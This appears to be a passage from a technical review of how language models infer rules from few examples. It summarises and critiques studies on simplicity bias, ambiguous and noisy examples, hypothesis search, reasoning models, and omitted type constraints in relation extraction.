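| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 31% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 63% | 55% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 45% | 55% |
| An explanation after each example | 61% | 64% |
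| Half the examples replaced by ones that only this rule fits | 66% | 52% |

In the last row, the prompt includes those eight examples, and the usual rule no longer fits because it gets half the labels wrong. A learner that kept to fitting rules would have labelled every test case by the other rule, but text-davinci-002 did so barely more than half the time. Its preference for the usual rule was so strong that it often failed to use the examples. Changing the label words got this model to use the other rule slightly more often than supplying the decisive examples did. But new label words and instructions helped only with some features. When the alternative rule was whether all the words of one sentence also appear in the other, both made text-davinci-002 slightly less likely to use it.

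GPT-3 is long out of date, and these percentages are no guide to current models, although researchers can test those in the same way.

### Simple rules and rules that explain everything

The prior may favour simple rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave several models labelled examples of invented numerical concepts, each defined by basic logic and arithmetic. The models did better on concepts with shorter definitions. A preference for short rules would explain this result, since a learner that guesses the simplest fitting rule will be right more often when the target is simple. But difficulty in handling long rules would also explain it, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

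*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) examines the explanations that models propose. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler explanation is better. Each problem describes a tree of invented categories, with names such as "wumpus", but leaves out some of the facts. The model is given observations that the missing facts would explain and has to propose what is missing. In an illustration with real animals, three statements explain the observations: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A model could also explain them with five statements, by saying separately that rats are mammals, that squirrels are mammals and that cats are hairy.

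Both answers explain everything observed, but the longer one includes nothing about mice. Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains all the observations and strongly correct if it matches the missing facts exactly. They also compute a quality score by taking the average number of times each statement in the answer is used to explain the observations and dividing it by the same average for the missing facts. In the illustration, each of the three missing facts is used three times, while the five statements in the longer answer are used ten times in total, an average of two. The longer answer therefore has a quality score of 2/3, or 0.67.

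With one missing fact and a tree one level deep, every model tested without special help scored above 80% on both weak correctness (explaining all the observations) and strong correctness (matching the missing facts). When problems had several missing facts, adding a second level lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all but one model. On trees four levels deep, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but few answers matched the missing facts. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better throughout. Their weak correctness was close to perfect on the shallower trees, but their strong correctness was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

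Models commonly made unnecessary statements without using the categories already given, or repeated an observation as its own explanation. Repeating the observations is the extreme case of an overly narrow rule, because it covers exactly what the model has seen. Models also reversed statements, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats".

These results show that even recent models can fit every observation without finding the simplest explanation that does so. They don't show that the models are biased against simple explanations, since a model may give an explanation with five statements because it never found the one with three.

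Preferring the simplest rule would not always help either. In the animal example, the simplest rule is broader than its rivals and is correct, but in the founder example, the simplest rule, "x was founded by y", is too broad. A prior that favours short rules tends to leave out type constraints, while the size principle tends to restore them. Which effect is stronger depends on how strong the prior is and how many positive examples the learner has seen.

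### Examples that separate the likely rules

A model's preference among rules matters less when the examples distinguish those rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with countries and cities. The pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the answer for the United States could be Washington or New York. The pairs Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only "largest city". In the paper's analysis, the model's error falls exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate set by the competing rule that the examples distinguish least well from the correct one.

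The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. One task paired countries with sports, and the other paired companies with people such as their founders. Each task had a pool of ten ambiguous pairs, which several rules could explain, and a pool of ten identifying pairs, which pointed more clearly to one rule. The test questions were the same for both pools. The table gives the accuracy of the larger model.

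| Examples in the prompt | Sports, ambiguous | Sports, identifying | People, ambiguous | People, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 42% | 71% | 94% |
| 4 | 27% | 54% | 71% | 93% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% | 65% | 85% |

On the sports task, the advantage of identifying examples over ambiguous ones grew from 16 percentage points with two examples to 40 with eight. Two identifying examples worked twice as well as eight ambiguous ones. On the people task, the advantage stayed at 20 to 23 points, and at about 17 in the smaller model. Tong and colleagues say that the gap generally widens with more examples, but it did so only on the sports task. Accuracy on the people task was high even with ambiguous examples, as one would expect if the model already favoured the intended rule.

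The two pools contained different pairs, which may have differed in other ways, such as how well known they were. Tong and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that let them control the evidence exactly. A small transformer saw pairs of numbers, each with a result, and had to work out whether the hidden operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). All three operations give 0 for the pair (0, 0), but they give three different results for 242 other pairs. Each example had a 5% chance of showing a wrong result.

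The models' error depended heavily on the share of informative examples. When a quarter of the examples were informative on average, the error after eight examples was 0.45, only slightly below the 0.50 the models reached after a single example that was certain to be informative. After 64 examples, the error fell to 0.05 when a quarter were informative and to 0.003 when all were. Bayesian learning predicts this pattern, but these were small models trained only for this task.

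### What happens inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the inferred rule in a model's internal activity. Most of this work studies how a model produces an answer, such as "Tokyo" for "Japan". It is an open question whether the same activity guides a rule the model writes out.

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) propose that a model finds what several words have in common by averaging their vectors, rather than by going through a list of candidate rules. On this view, the model then strengthens features that tend to matter when things are grouped together, such as being a bird, rather than features that usually don't, such as having a vowel as the second letter. It learned this strengthening in training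 and applies it in the same way to every set of examples.

To test the proposal, researchers gave five small models lists of four words from familiar categories, such as birds or sports, and measured how the context changed the vector of the last word. One fixed transformation of the average predicted this change about as well as a more flexible method that could adapt to each list. On new lists from known categories, it reached more than 80% of the best score possible for a method that ignores word order. It also worked for categories that weren't used to fit it. Its predictions of the models' actual answers were less consistent. They were better than those of the plain average for three models, about the same for one and worse for another.

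Lepori and colleagues regard their proposal as compatible with a Bayesian description of what the model achieves. Taken literally, though, it does not obviously explain the size principle, under which the advantage of a narrower rule grows with every example. A feature that all the examples share is just as strong in the average of two vectors as in the average of eight. Their main analysis used only lists of four words, so it does not settle whether the advantage grows with more examples.

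When the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs, the model has to infer a relation instead of a category. Earlier work found that the model stores this relation in a function vector. Certain attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another, produce the vector at the end of the prompt. If a researcher adds the function vector to the model's activity on a prompt without examples, the model often still carries out the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the function vector for several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that each example produces on its own. Adding this sum to a prompt without examples also had most of the same effect.

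The weight an example gets depends partly on how ambiguous it is. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. An ambiguous example might have an output identical to its input, which fits both "copy the word" and a rule that changes certain letters. The attention heads gave more weight to the unambiguous examples even when the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, and the preference was stronger when they didn't. In prompts without such ambiguity, the heads mostly gave more weight to later examples.

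This loosely resembles Bayes's rule, under which log-likelihoods also add up and an example that fits two rules equally well favors neither. But Bayes's rule doesn't justify the extra weight on later examples, because a Bayesian learner treats the first and last examples alike when order carries no information.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads whose output translates into words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head gives words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Other heads then retrieve the answer. On average, 73% of a task's task-describing heads were active both when the prompt described the task in words and when it gave examples.

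When the model answered wrongly, the heads for the intended task tended to be less active. Ambiguous examples could also activate a competing task. For example, a prompt meant to ask for a product's maker led the model to retrieve its country. Strengthening the heads for the intended task corrected some wrong answers. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with more examples in the prompt, as did the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

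The words these heads produce are often less specific than the rule. For example, "cities" names the type of answer but fits "capital" and "largest city" equally well, so a model in this state could have the right type constraint without having determined the relation. In the founder example, the usual error is to infer the right relation but miss the type constraints.

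## How models search for a rule, and whether they apply the rule they state

The simplest way to get a rule from a model is to show it the labelled cases and ask for one. The model writes a single answer, which still has to be checked against the cases. Most attempts to improve on this have the model write several candidate rules. Chen and colleagues sort these methods into selection (keep the candidates that fit), iteration (revise a candidate until it fits) and evolution (combine and extend candidates).

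### Proposing, testing and revising candidates

*Hypothesis Search* (2023) is a method for selecting among rules that a language model proposes. The model writes several rules in ordinary language, then translates them into computer programs. Running each program on the examples shows whether the rule reproduces them. The design draws on Bayesian models of human induction and the idea that a learner can consider a few candidates instead of every possible rule. Chen and colleagues describe the model or a person also shortening the list of candidates. Many candidates repeat one another in different words, so a later method, Mixture of Concepts, has the model list distinct concepts first and write a rule for each.

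Suppose a model proposes five rules for the four original founder cases, and a program tests them.

| Candidate | Cases right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "y has led x" | 2 of 4 | removed |
| "x is associated with y" | 2 of 4 | removed |
| "x was founded by y" | 4 of 4 | kept |
| "company founded by a person" | 4 of 4 | kept |
| "organisation founded by a person" | 4 of 4 | kept |

The test removes the first two candidates because both accept Nadella and Mulally. It keeps the target rule and both incomplete ones. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the target rule is among them. If the model writes it one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing it at least once. But the target rule will still tie with every incomplete rule that fits the examples.

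When several rules fit the examples equally well, choosing between them requires something other than the examples. Choosing the rule the model proposes most often only follows the model's prior. Holding out some cases for a final test doesn't help if they come from the same company register as the examples.

A program that tests the founder rules also needs outside facts. It can work out whether a list of numbers is sorted, but it has to look up who founded Visa and whether Saint Petersburg is an organisation. Experiments on these methods mostly use number lists, ciphers and small grids, for which a program needs no outside knowledge.

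Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, added revision. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees the examples and writes one or five candidate rules.
2. A program applies each candidate to the examples and picks the one that gets the most right.
3. GPT-4 receives the examples that this candidate got wrong, with the expected output and the rule's output for each, and writes new candidates.

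The loop ends when a candidate rule gets every example right, or after three rounds. In the founder example, GPT-4 might start with "y has led x", and the feedback would show that this rule wrongly accepts Nadella and Mulally. It might then change "led" to "founded", which gets all four examples right and ends the loop. None of the mismatches involved a city or a bank, so nothing in the feedback would prompt the model to add a type constraint. The rule "y has led x, except Nadella and Mulally" would also end the loop, although it lists the exceptions instead of giving a condition that excludes them.

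Qiu and colleagues tried this on four kinds of task. GPT-4 had to find which objects set off a machine, translate invented commands into sequences of symbols, or transform either lists of numbers or five-by-five coloured grids. The table gives the share of tasks for which it got every new case right. In the first row, GPT-4 answered each new case without writing a rule.

| Method | Machine | Commands | Lists | Grids |
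|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 28% | 0% | 40% | 14% |
| One candidate, one round | 45% | 46% | 42% | 4% |
| Five candidates, one round | 48% | 70% | 52% | 9% |
| One candidate, up to three rounds | 47% | 95% | 53% | 7% |
| Five candidates, up to three rounds | 59% | 85% | 61% | 15% |

More candidates and more rounds usually helped, except on the commands task, where one candidate per round did better than five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the loop may overfit, because it scores candidates only on the examples given and may select rules that work less well on new cases. A larger pool gives the loop more chances to select such a rule. When GPT-4 gave itself feedback instead of using the checking program, it solved none of the commands tasks.

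### When some of the labels are wrong

Discarding every rule that contradicts an example is safe only if all the labels are right. Suppose someone adds the cities and banks to the founder prompt but mislabels (Red Cross, Henry Dunant) as "does not fit". That one label eliminates the target rule, and the only one of the 18 candidates considered earlier that remains is "company founded by a person", which is too narrow.

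*Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models cope with errors in the examples. Each prompt contained ten input-output pairs, up to three of them wrong, and warned the model that some might be wrong. The model wrote its rule as a Python function, and a task counted as solved only if the function gave the right output for ten new inputs. Some tasks used a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, or an Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Others used lists of numbers. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

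| Model and task | No wrong pairs | One in ten | Two in ten | Three in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, lists | 40% | 37% | 32% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50% | 24% | 15% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43% | 41% | 35% | 31% |

When one of the ten example pairs was wrong, DeepSeek-V3's score on the Caesar cipher halved, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. A single correct pair is enough to work out a Caesar shift, so the nine correct pairs still contained all the information the models needed.

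Average accuracy does not capture the whole effect. Li and colleagues also counted how often a task had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, with and without the wrong pairs. In one comparison, accuracy did not change, yet only 70% of the tasks had the same outcome, so the model must have stopped solving 15% of the tasks and started solving a different 15%. Li and colleagues regard this as a sign of unstable reasoning, but some of it may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run on the clean examples would reveal.

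To deal with wrong examples, Li and colleagues ask the model for rules based on random subsets of the examples, since a small subset may contain no wrong pairs, and for one rule based on the full set. A program scores each rule on all the examples. The model then revises the best rule, and a revision is kept only if it scores higher. This continues until the score passes a set threshold, which can be below 100%. In one type of task, the model had to infer that sums were in base 8, with an ordinary decimal sum as the wrong example. GPT-4o solved 51% of these tasks with the new method and at most 18% with the others, but it solved only 5% of the tasks in base 7. The two types of task are about equally complex, and Li and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models depend on familiar patterns.

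This method can tolerate a wrong label, but it still gives the top score to an incomplete rule that agrees with every example.

### Whether written-out reasoning helps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models were worse at finding rules than non-reasoning models, even though they can propose, check and revise candidates in the text they write before answering. The researchers invented variants of chess, poker, a dice game and blackjack, each with some normal rules and some hidden special ones. In the chess variant, a normal rule might let one piece move diagonally as a bishop does, while a special rule lets another move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. In blackjack, a special rule might let a hand with a prime total win even if it exceeds 21.

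The models read a record of play and had to state the rules. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the conference slides for the same work, shows a chess record that gives only the start and end square of each move. Each piece appeared at least three times in a game. GPT-4o then judged whether each stated rule matched the hidden one, by majority vote over three attempts.

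Most of the eight models got over 90% of the normal rules right. On the special chess rule described above, models that don't write out their reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other three games.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to three sources: asking the wrong question (breakdown errors), answering a question wrongly (solving errors) and misreporting the result (summary errors). They divide solving errors into three types. Two people classified the failures of three reasoning models, and the table gives the range of each error type's share of failures across models and games.

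| Error | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The model examines irrelevant features, such as whether a square's row and column add up to a prime | 3–14% |
| Solving: misplaced arithmetic | The model calculates with things that the rule does not treat as quantities | 40–61% |
| Solving: overgeneralisation | The model extends a pattern from a few cases without checking the rest | 10–29% |
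| Solving: invented rule | The model states a condition that nothing in the record supports | 11–26% |
| Summary | The model finds the rule but writes down a different one | 1–8% |

Checking the stated rule against the moves already noted would have caught some of these errors. In one case of misplaced arithmetic, the hidden rule was that the piece moves in a straight line and then two squares vertically. The model noted moves of 2 by 8 and 2 by 11 squares, calculated the straight-line distance of another move, and concluded that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about 8. But a move of 2 by 11 squares has a straight-line distance of 11.2, so the stated rule excludes a move the model had just noted.

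Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. At each step of reasoning, the model moves its current answer m towards the correct answer y*, with some random error:

new m = m + γ[α(y* − m) + ε]

Here α measures how relevant the step is, ε is random error with variance σ², and γ is how far the model shifts its answer in response. They conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as steps accumulate, so that there is always a best length of reasoning. Their own formula for identical steps does not support this. It can be rewritten as

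error after N steps = C + (b − C)ρ²ᴺ, where ρ = 1 − γα and C = γ²σ²/(1 − ρ²)

and b is the squared error at the start. Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, the error moves steadily towards C and never turns round. With b = 1, α = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.25, it falls from 1 towards 0.05 and stays there however long the model continues. Extra steps start to do harm only if something changes along the way, for instance if later steps are noisier than earlier ones. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a more conditional result from simple attention models: depending on the setting, more reasoning steps can help, level off or do harm.

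Jin and colleagues propose a remedy with a part for each source of error. They give the model a template for identifying the elements of the game, proposing rules and verifying them. They also give it a sample of reasoning to steer it away from arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to keep it from reasoning for too long. Together these changes raised accuracy on the first three special rules in chess and dice by 20–40%, and in most games the reasoning models moved ahead of the other models.

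Part of this gain may come from hints in the prompt. The template gives "a prime number sequence" as an example of a property to look for, and the sample reasoning mentions alternating colours. Both are hidden rules in the poker variant. Including the right kind of rule in a prompt changes the model's prior over rules as well as its reasoning.

Another weakness of the main comparison is that it didn't test the same model with and without reasoning. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in the experiment has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so its lower score may be partly due to its size. Size doesn't explain the low scores of o3, OpenAI's large reasoning model.

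*SyntaxBench* (2026) ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, using tasks that involve manipulating the characters in a text. With four examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 95% right without reasoning and 89% with it. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered. *SyntaxBench* suggests that on easy tasks, written-out reasoning adds little except variation in the format of answers. These results support the claim that reasoning can hurt, but they concern easy operations, not the obscure rules on which Jin and colleagues found the largest gaps.

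By contrast, in Sun and Saparov's experiments on missing facts, described in the previous section, the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the rest throughout. The examples may explain why o3 did badly at one kind of induction and well at another. The game records gave a few moves per piece, and many numerical patterns can fit a few moves. The missing-fact problems used categories and simple statements, which leave less room for misplaced arithmetic.

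### Whether the stated rule produces the labels

A model may label new cases wrongly even when it has written a correct rule. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had proposed to new cases, and it consistently did worse than a program applying the same rules. On the commands task, the share of tasks solved was over 80% with the program and almost zero with GPT-4. Applying those rules takes many nested steps, which GPT-4 could not carry out reliably even though it could write the rules.

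Sherburn and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which a model labels examples correctly but states the wrong rule. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) until it correctly labelled at least 90% of both ordinary and unusual strings for ten simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". When they asked it to state the rule behind its labels, it was wrong in all 200 trials. Fine-tuning it on correct explanations barely helped, and its accuracy stayed at zero for seven of the ten rules. It often named the right word but the wrong condition. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", one of its answers was that the text contains "sharp" and a noun.

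A wrong answer of this kind might still describe GPT-3's behaviour accurately, if GPT-3 had learned a different rule that gave the same labels. Sherburn and colleagues looked for such cases by hand, reading 200 of the rules that models had stated from examples in the prompt, including all 120 from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and hundreds more from the fine-tuned models. Every rule they read either was the expected one or contradicted the examples.

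No wrong rule in this experiment was like "x was founded by y", which fits every example in the prompt but fails elsewhere. Such a rule was unlikely from the models without fine-tuning, because each of their prompts contained 64 examples, half of them unusual strings. The prompts for the fine-tuned models contained only 32 ordinary strings, although these models had seen unusual ones in training. The wrong rules came from the models' failure to use the examples, and a prompt with four examples might produce a different mix of errors.

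Loo and colleagues found much closer agreement between rules and labels. In their experiment with invented adjectives, 96.3% of GPT-4's labels for the 34 simpler rules agreed with the rule it had just stated. They conclude that the rule and the labels probably come from a common representation inside the model. However, the prompt told GPT-4 to explain its rule before labelling the objects. GPT-4 could have produced the labels by reading the rule it had written, even if it would have labelled the objects differently without writing one.

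Their other results suggest that stating a rule changed the labels. GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects in the last quarter of the sequence correctly when it wasn't asked for a rule, but only 93.4% when it was. Fewer than half of its final rules matched the hidden ones, so judging GPT-4 by its written rules would underestimate how well it labelled without being asked for one. Loo and colleagues ran each list of objects only once, so part of the drop may be chance, but accuracy also fell on the 78 harder rules, from 73.7% to 68.7%.

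Those harder rules depend on the other objects in the set. Under one of them, an object counts as "wudsy" if it has the same colour as another object. GPT-4's final rule for this concept was in effect "large circle or medium triangle or small circle that is not green", which agreed with only 39% of the labels. GPT-4 often strung together features of earlier positive examples in this way. None of its 78 final rules compared objects with one another, and none matched the hidden rule. A Bayesian model that searched for short logical rules, which could include comparisons between objects, found 22.7% of the harder rules and 82.4% of the simpler ones.

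People may not reason like that Bayesian model either. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, on people's answers to the same task. On new lists of objects, the fine-tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, and its pattern of right and wrong answers was closer to theirs than the Bayesian model's was. When they trained Gemma-7B on the correct labels instead, the figure was 57.6%. The model trained on people's answers fit them about as well on 20 rules left out of its training, but the training hardly helped with rules about the most or least common colour, because it had included no comparisons of that kind.

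Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may add features to fit each new example instead of looking for the shortest rule. This is a conjecture, because the evidence about people consists of the labels they gave. The earlier researchers who collected those labels also asked for descriptions, but found them much less specific than the rules people seemed to be using. The link to language models is also indirect, because the strung-together rules came from GPT-4 and the model that closely matched people was a fine-tuned Gemma-7B.

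All of these results on stated rules come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Current models may describe their own labelling better, and repeating the comparison with them would show whether they do.

An incomplete written rule does not prove that the model labels examples by an incomplete rule. A model might write "x was founded by y" and still reject (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great), because it applies the rule only to organisations without stating that limit. It might also write the full rule, with both type constraints, and then accept the pair because it has learned that Peter founded the city.

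To find out, a researcher can give the model the pair in two separate conversations. In one, the model is given the four original cases and labels the new pair without stating a rule. In the other, it labels the pair from the written rule alone, since it could use the original cases to fill in a condition that the rule lacks. A program that applies the rule literally gives a third answer, which shows what the wording alone implies.

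Whether to test the model's labels or its stated rule depends on how the rule will be used. If the model will sort the remaining cases, the user needs to test its labels. If the rule will go into a database definition or a written policy, the user needs to check the text, because other people and programs will apply it without the examples, and any condition missing from it will be missing from their decisions.

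## Rules that leave out a condition

The four labels in the founder prompt fit both the full rule and "x was founded by y", which leaves out the two type constraints. So the labels alone can't explain why a model would choose the shorter rule.

### Four possible causes

The omitted condition may be true of every example. In the four original cases, every x is an organisation and every y is a person, so knowing the types does not help to predict the labels. Programs that learn decision trees measure how much a condition helps by its information gain, the amount by which knowing whether the condition holds reduces uncertainty about the label. With two positive and two negative examples, the uncertainty starts at one bit. Knowing whether y founded x removes all of it, while the condition that x is an organisation has an information gain of zero. A learner that adds only conditions that help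 to separate the examples will therefore leave out the condition that x is an organisation.

A condition on type may also be redundant when the types vary among the examples, because the negative examples differ from the positive ones in some other respect. Suppose the prompt also lists (Lake Geneva, Tim Cook) as a negative example. The information gain of "x is an organisation" rises from zero to 0.17 bits, but "y founded x" still explains every label on its own, because Cook did not found Lake Geneva. (Saint Petersburg, Peter the Great) is a more useful negative example, because Peter did found the city and only a condition on type can explain the label.

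A model may also be more likely to output the shorter of two rules that fit the examples. Or it may omit the condition because the rule's wording already seems to imply it. For example, a reader may take "founded by" to link a company to a human founder, so stating those types would seem unnecessary.

| Possible cause | Change that should restore the condition |
|---|---|
| The condition holds of every example | Add a negative example that breaks it |
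| The negative examples also differ in another way | Make the added example match the positive ones in every other respect |
| The model prefers short rules | Ask separately for the type of x and the type of y |
| The wording seems to imply the condition | Use an invented relation whose name suggests no types |

Asking for the types separately would also help if the model had left them out as too obvious to mention, so that change alone isn't enough to tell the last two causes apart.

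### Entity types in relation extraction

In relation extraction, a program reads sentences and decides whether two things named in them have a certain relation, such as that between a company and its founder. In the few-shot version, it gets only a few example sentences for each relation.

Some systems for this task write explicit rules that always include the type of each entity, or named thing. *Learning to Generate Rules for Realistic Few-Shot Relation Classification* (Singh and Blanco, 2024) describes one that can build a rule from a single sentence. It finds a word whose meaning is close to the description of the relation, replaces each of the two names with its type, and allows any words in between. For "organisation founded by", such a rule matches a person, a form of the verb "found" and an organisation.

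The rule contains both types even though the system had no negative example to compare with the positive one. So a condition that every example meets can still end up in the rule if the format has a place for it. But the rule copies its types from its example, so one built from a sentence about Henry Huntington founding a library would miss Visa, whose founder was a bank.

The rule "x was founded by y" leaves out the types of x and y. Rules with fixed places for types can leave out other conditions instead. Singh and Blanco examined 100 errors made by their best method, 50 with one example per relation and 50 with five. Overly general rules caused 30% of the errors with one example and 20% of those with five. One rule for "founded by" accepted any person and organisation linked by a noun, even if the noun didn't indicate founding. It matched a sentence about Jon Patricof, the chief operating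 officer of Tribeca Enterprises, and wrongly identified him as the company's founder.

Because people can read these rules, they can add missing conditions. Two experts each spent two hours editing the rules for a person's date of birth. Before editing, precision (the share of accepted cases that are correct) was 12%, and recall (the share of correct cases that the rules accept) was 51%. One expert raised precision to 62% and recall to 81%. The other raised precision to 82%, but recall fell to 41%, which suggests that some of the edits made the rules too strict.

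Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Grasping the Essentials*, argue that a few examples give "incomplete and biased supervision". A relation restricts which entities it can link, and a few sentences may cover only part of what it allows. In their example, the relation is between a thing and its location, and neither of the two sentences is about a structure, although the relation also applies to structures. A learner that copied the sentences closely would wrongly exclude structures. Incomplete examples can therefore lead a learner to add a condition, if it requires what the examples share, or to omit one, if it ignores what they share.

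In one study, examples made GPT-3.5 less strict when it judged whether pairs of entities fitted a written definition of a relation. On a dataset of news sentences, adding ten positive and ten negative examples lowered precision from 50% to 40% and raised recall from 38% to 65%. On a dataset based on relations from Wikidata, a public database, adding five of each also lowered precision and raised recall, but by less. The researchers picked the negative examples at random, so probably few of them were near misses.

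Zhou and colleagues therefore start from the definition instead. Their method has a language model write varied example sentences for the definition, trains a smaller model on them, and then generates more examples to correct the smaller model's mistakes. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 68% on the news sentences and 78% on the Wikidata relations, compared with 49% and 55% for GPT-3.5 with examples.

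Examples seem to be more useful when a model only has to choose among relations. *LLM-OREF* (2025) found a substantial improvement when the prompt gave examples of the available relations and the model picked the most likely one. A model can do this without knowing exactly which cases each relation covers. For Saint Petersburg and Peter the Great, "founded by" may be the best choice on the list even if its definition excludes cities.

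More recent work checks the types in a separate step. In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) first ask a language model whether the two entities in a new sentence have the types that each candidate relation requires. They then give the same model an example sentence for each remaining relation and ask whether the relation holds in the new sentence. The filter discards 86% of the candidate relations and improves precision with no noticeable loss of recall. But it takes the required types as given, so its success doesn't show that a model would infer them from examples.

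The 86% figure also suggests how the relation itself could become the redundant condition. If most wrong candidates have the wrong types, a learner can reject them by type alone, without learning how a founder differs from a chief executive.

Chakma and colleagues also tried several ways of adding examples to their original one. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on news sentences.

| Examples added | Precision | Recall |
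|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 40% |
| Four paraphrases of the original | 43% | 25% |
| Four new sentences written by the model | 37% | 40% |
| Four real sentences, chosen to be varied | 30% | 46% |
| Four chosen from both written and real sentences | 39% | 39% |

The paraphrases keep the same two entities, so all five examples have much in common, and the model accepted far fewer of the correct cases. It accepted more when the sentences varied. The smaller Qwen3-4B changed in the same directions.

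A feature that the positive examples share can therefore affect a model's labels even when no negative example shows that the feature matters. This counts against the idea that models simply ignore a condition that every example meets. However, the filter had already checked the broad types, so the shared features in this experiment were probably finer ones, such as particular names or phrases. A model might also use a shared feature when labelling cases but leave it out when writing a rule.

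### Omissions when the examples settle the rule

With the founder prompt, it is hard to tell how much of an omission is due to the examples and how much to the model. In InductionBench, Hua and colleagues gave models a characteristic sample for each set of string-rewriting rules, meaning a set of examples that is enough to determine the correct answer. They also told the models the alphabet, the type of rule and how many letters a rule could depend on.

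Suppose the target rule is "change c to b after ab", and the model writes "change c to b after b". The model has left out the condition that an a comes before the b. Hua and colleagues call a stated rule too general when its condition is only the end of the correct one, as "b" is the end of "ab".

| Input | Output under "after ab" | Output under "after b" |
|---|---|---|
| abc | abb | abb |
| bc | bc | **bb** |
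| bbc | bbc | **bbb** |
| cbc | cbc | **cbb** |

The strings abc and bbc differ only in their first letter, so bbc is a near miss that isolates the missing condition. With the alphabet a, b and c, the characteristic sample contains all 39 non-empty strings of up to three letters, and the shorter rule gets six of them wrong. Checking the rule against the examples would therefore reveal this omission, whereas "x was founded by y" fits all of its examples.

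OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best of the six models in the main comparison. The table gives its results on tasks in which each output letter depends on the input. Each row covers ten tasks, with three target rules per task in the first three rows and five in the last. The prompts contained twice as many strings as the characteristic sample.

| Letters a rule can depend on | Alphabet | Strings in the characteristic sample | Target rules found | Stated rules that were correct | Tasks with every example reproduced |
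|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 letters | 20 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 4 letters | 84 | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 letters | 340 | 73% | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 letters | 3,905 | 20% | 38% | 0% |

When rules could depend on four letters, o3-mini found 22 of the 30 target rules, but its answer reproduced all the examples in only one task out of ten. GPT-4o found three of the 30 rules and did not reproduce all the examples in any task. The length of the prompt may be part of the difficulty, because the number of examples grows steeply with the number of letters a rule can depend on. No published scores seem to exist for models newer than o3-mini (January 2025).

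As Hua and colleagues added new example strings to the prompt, the share of tasks in which a model reproduced every example fell steeply, to nearly zero when there were four or five times as many strings as in the characteristic sample. Repeating the original strings made the prompt just as long but lowered the share much less, so prompt length alone does not explain the drop. They conclude that the models' inductive reasoning is fragile. The added strings may also have been harder to use, because the characteristic sample for these tasks already contains every short string and any new one must be longer.

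The decline is not universal. *MatheMagic* (2025) asked models to work out an altered mathematical rule from examples and use it to answer questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73% with eight examples to 83% with 64 and 87% with 512. But GPT-5 didn't have to state the rule, and tests of labelling cases can give quite different results from tests of stating rules.

Hua and colleagues also classified the errors of o3-mini, o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. When a target rule was missing from an answer, the most common reason was that the model had written nothing resembling it. The second most common was that the model had left out part of the condition, which made the rule too general. Versions that were too specific were relatively rare. Most of the incorrect rules that models wrote were completely wrong, and a notable share of the rest were too general. Models seldom gave the right condition with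 the wrong output letter.

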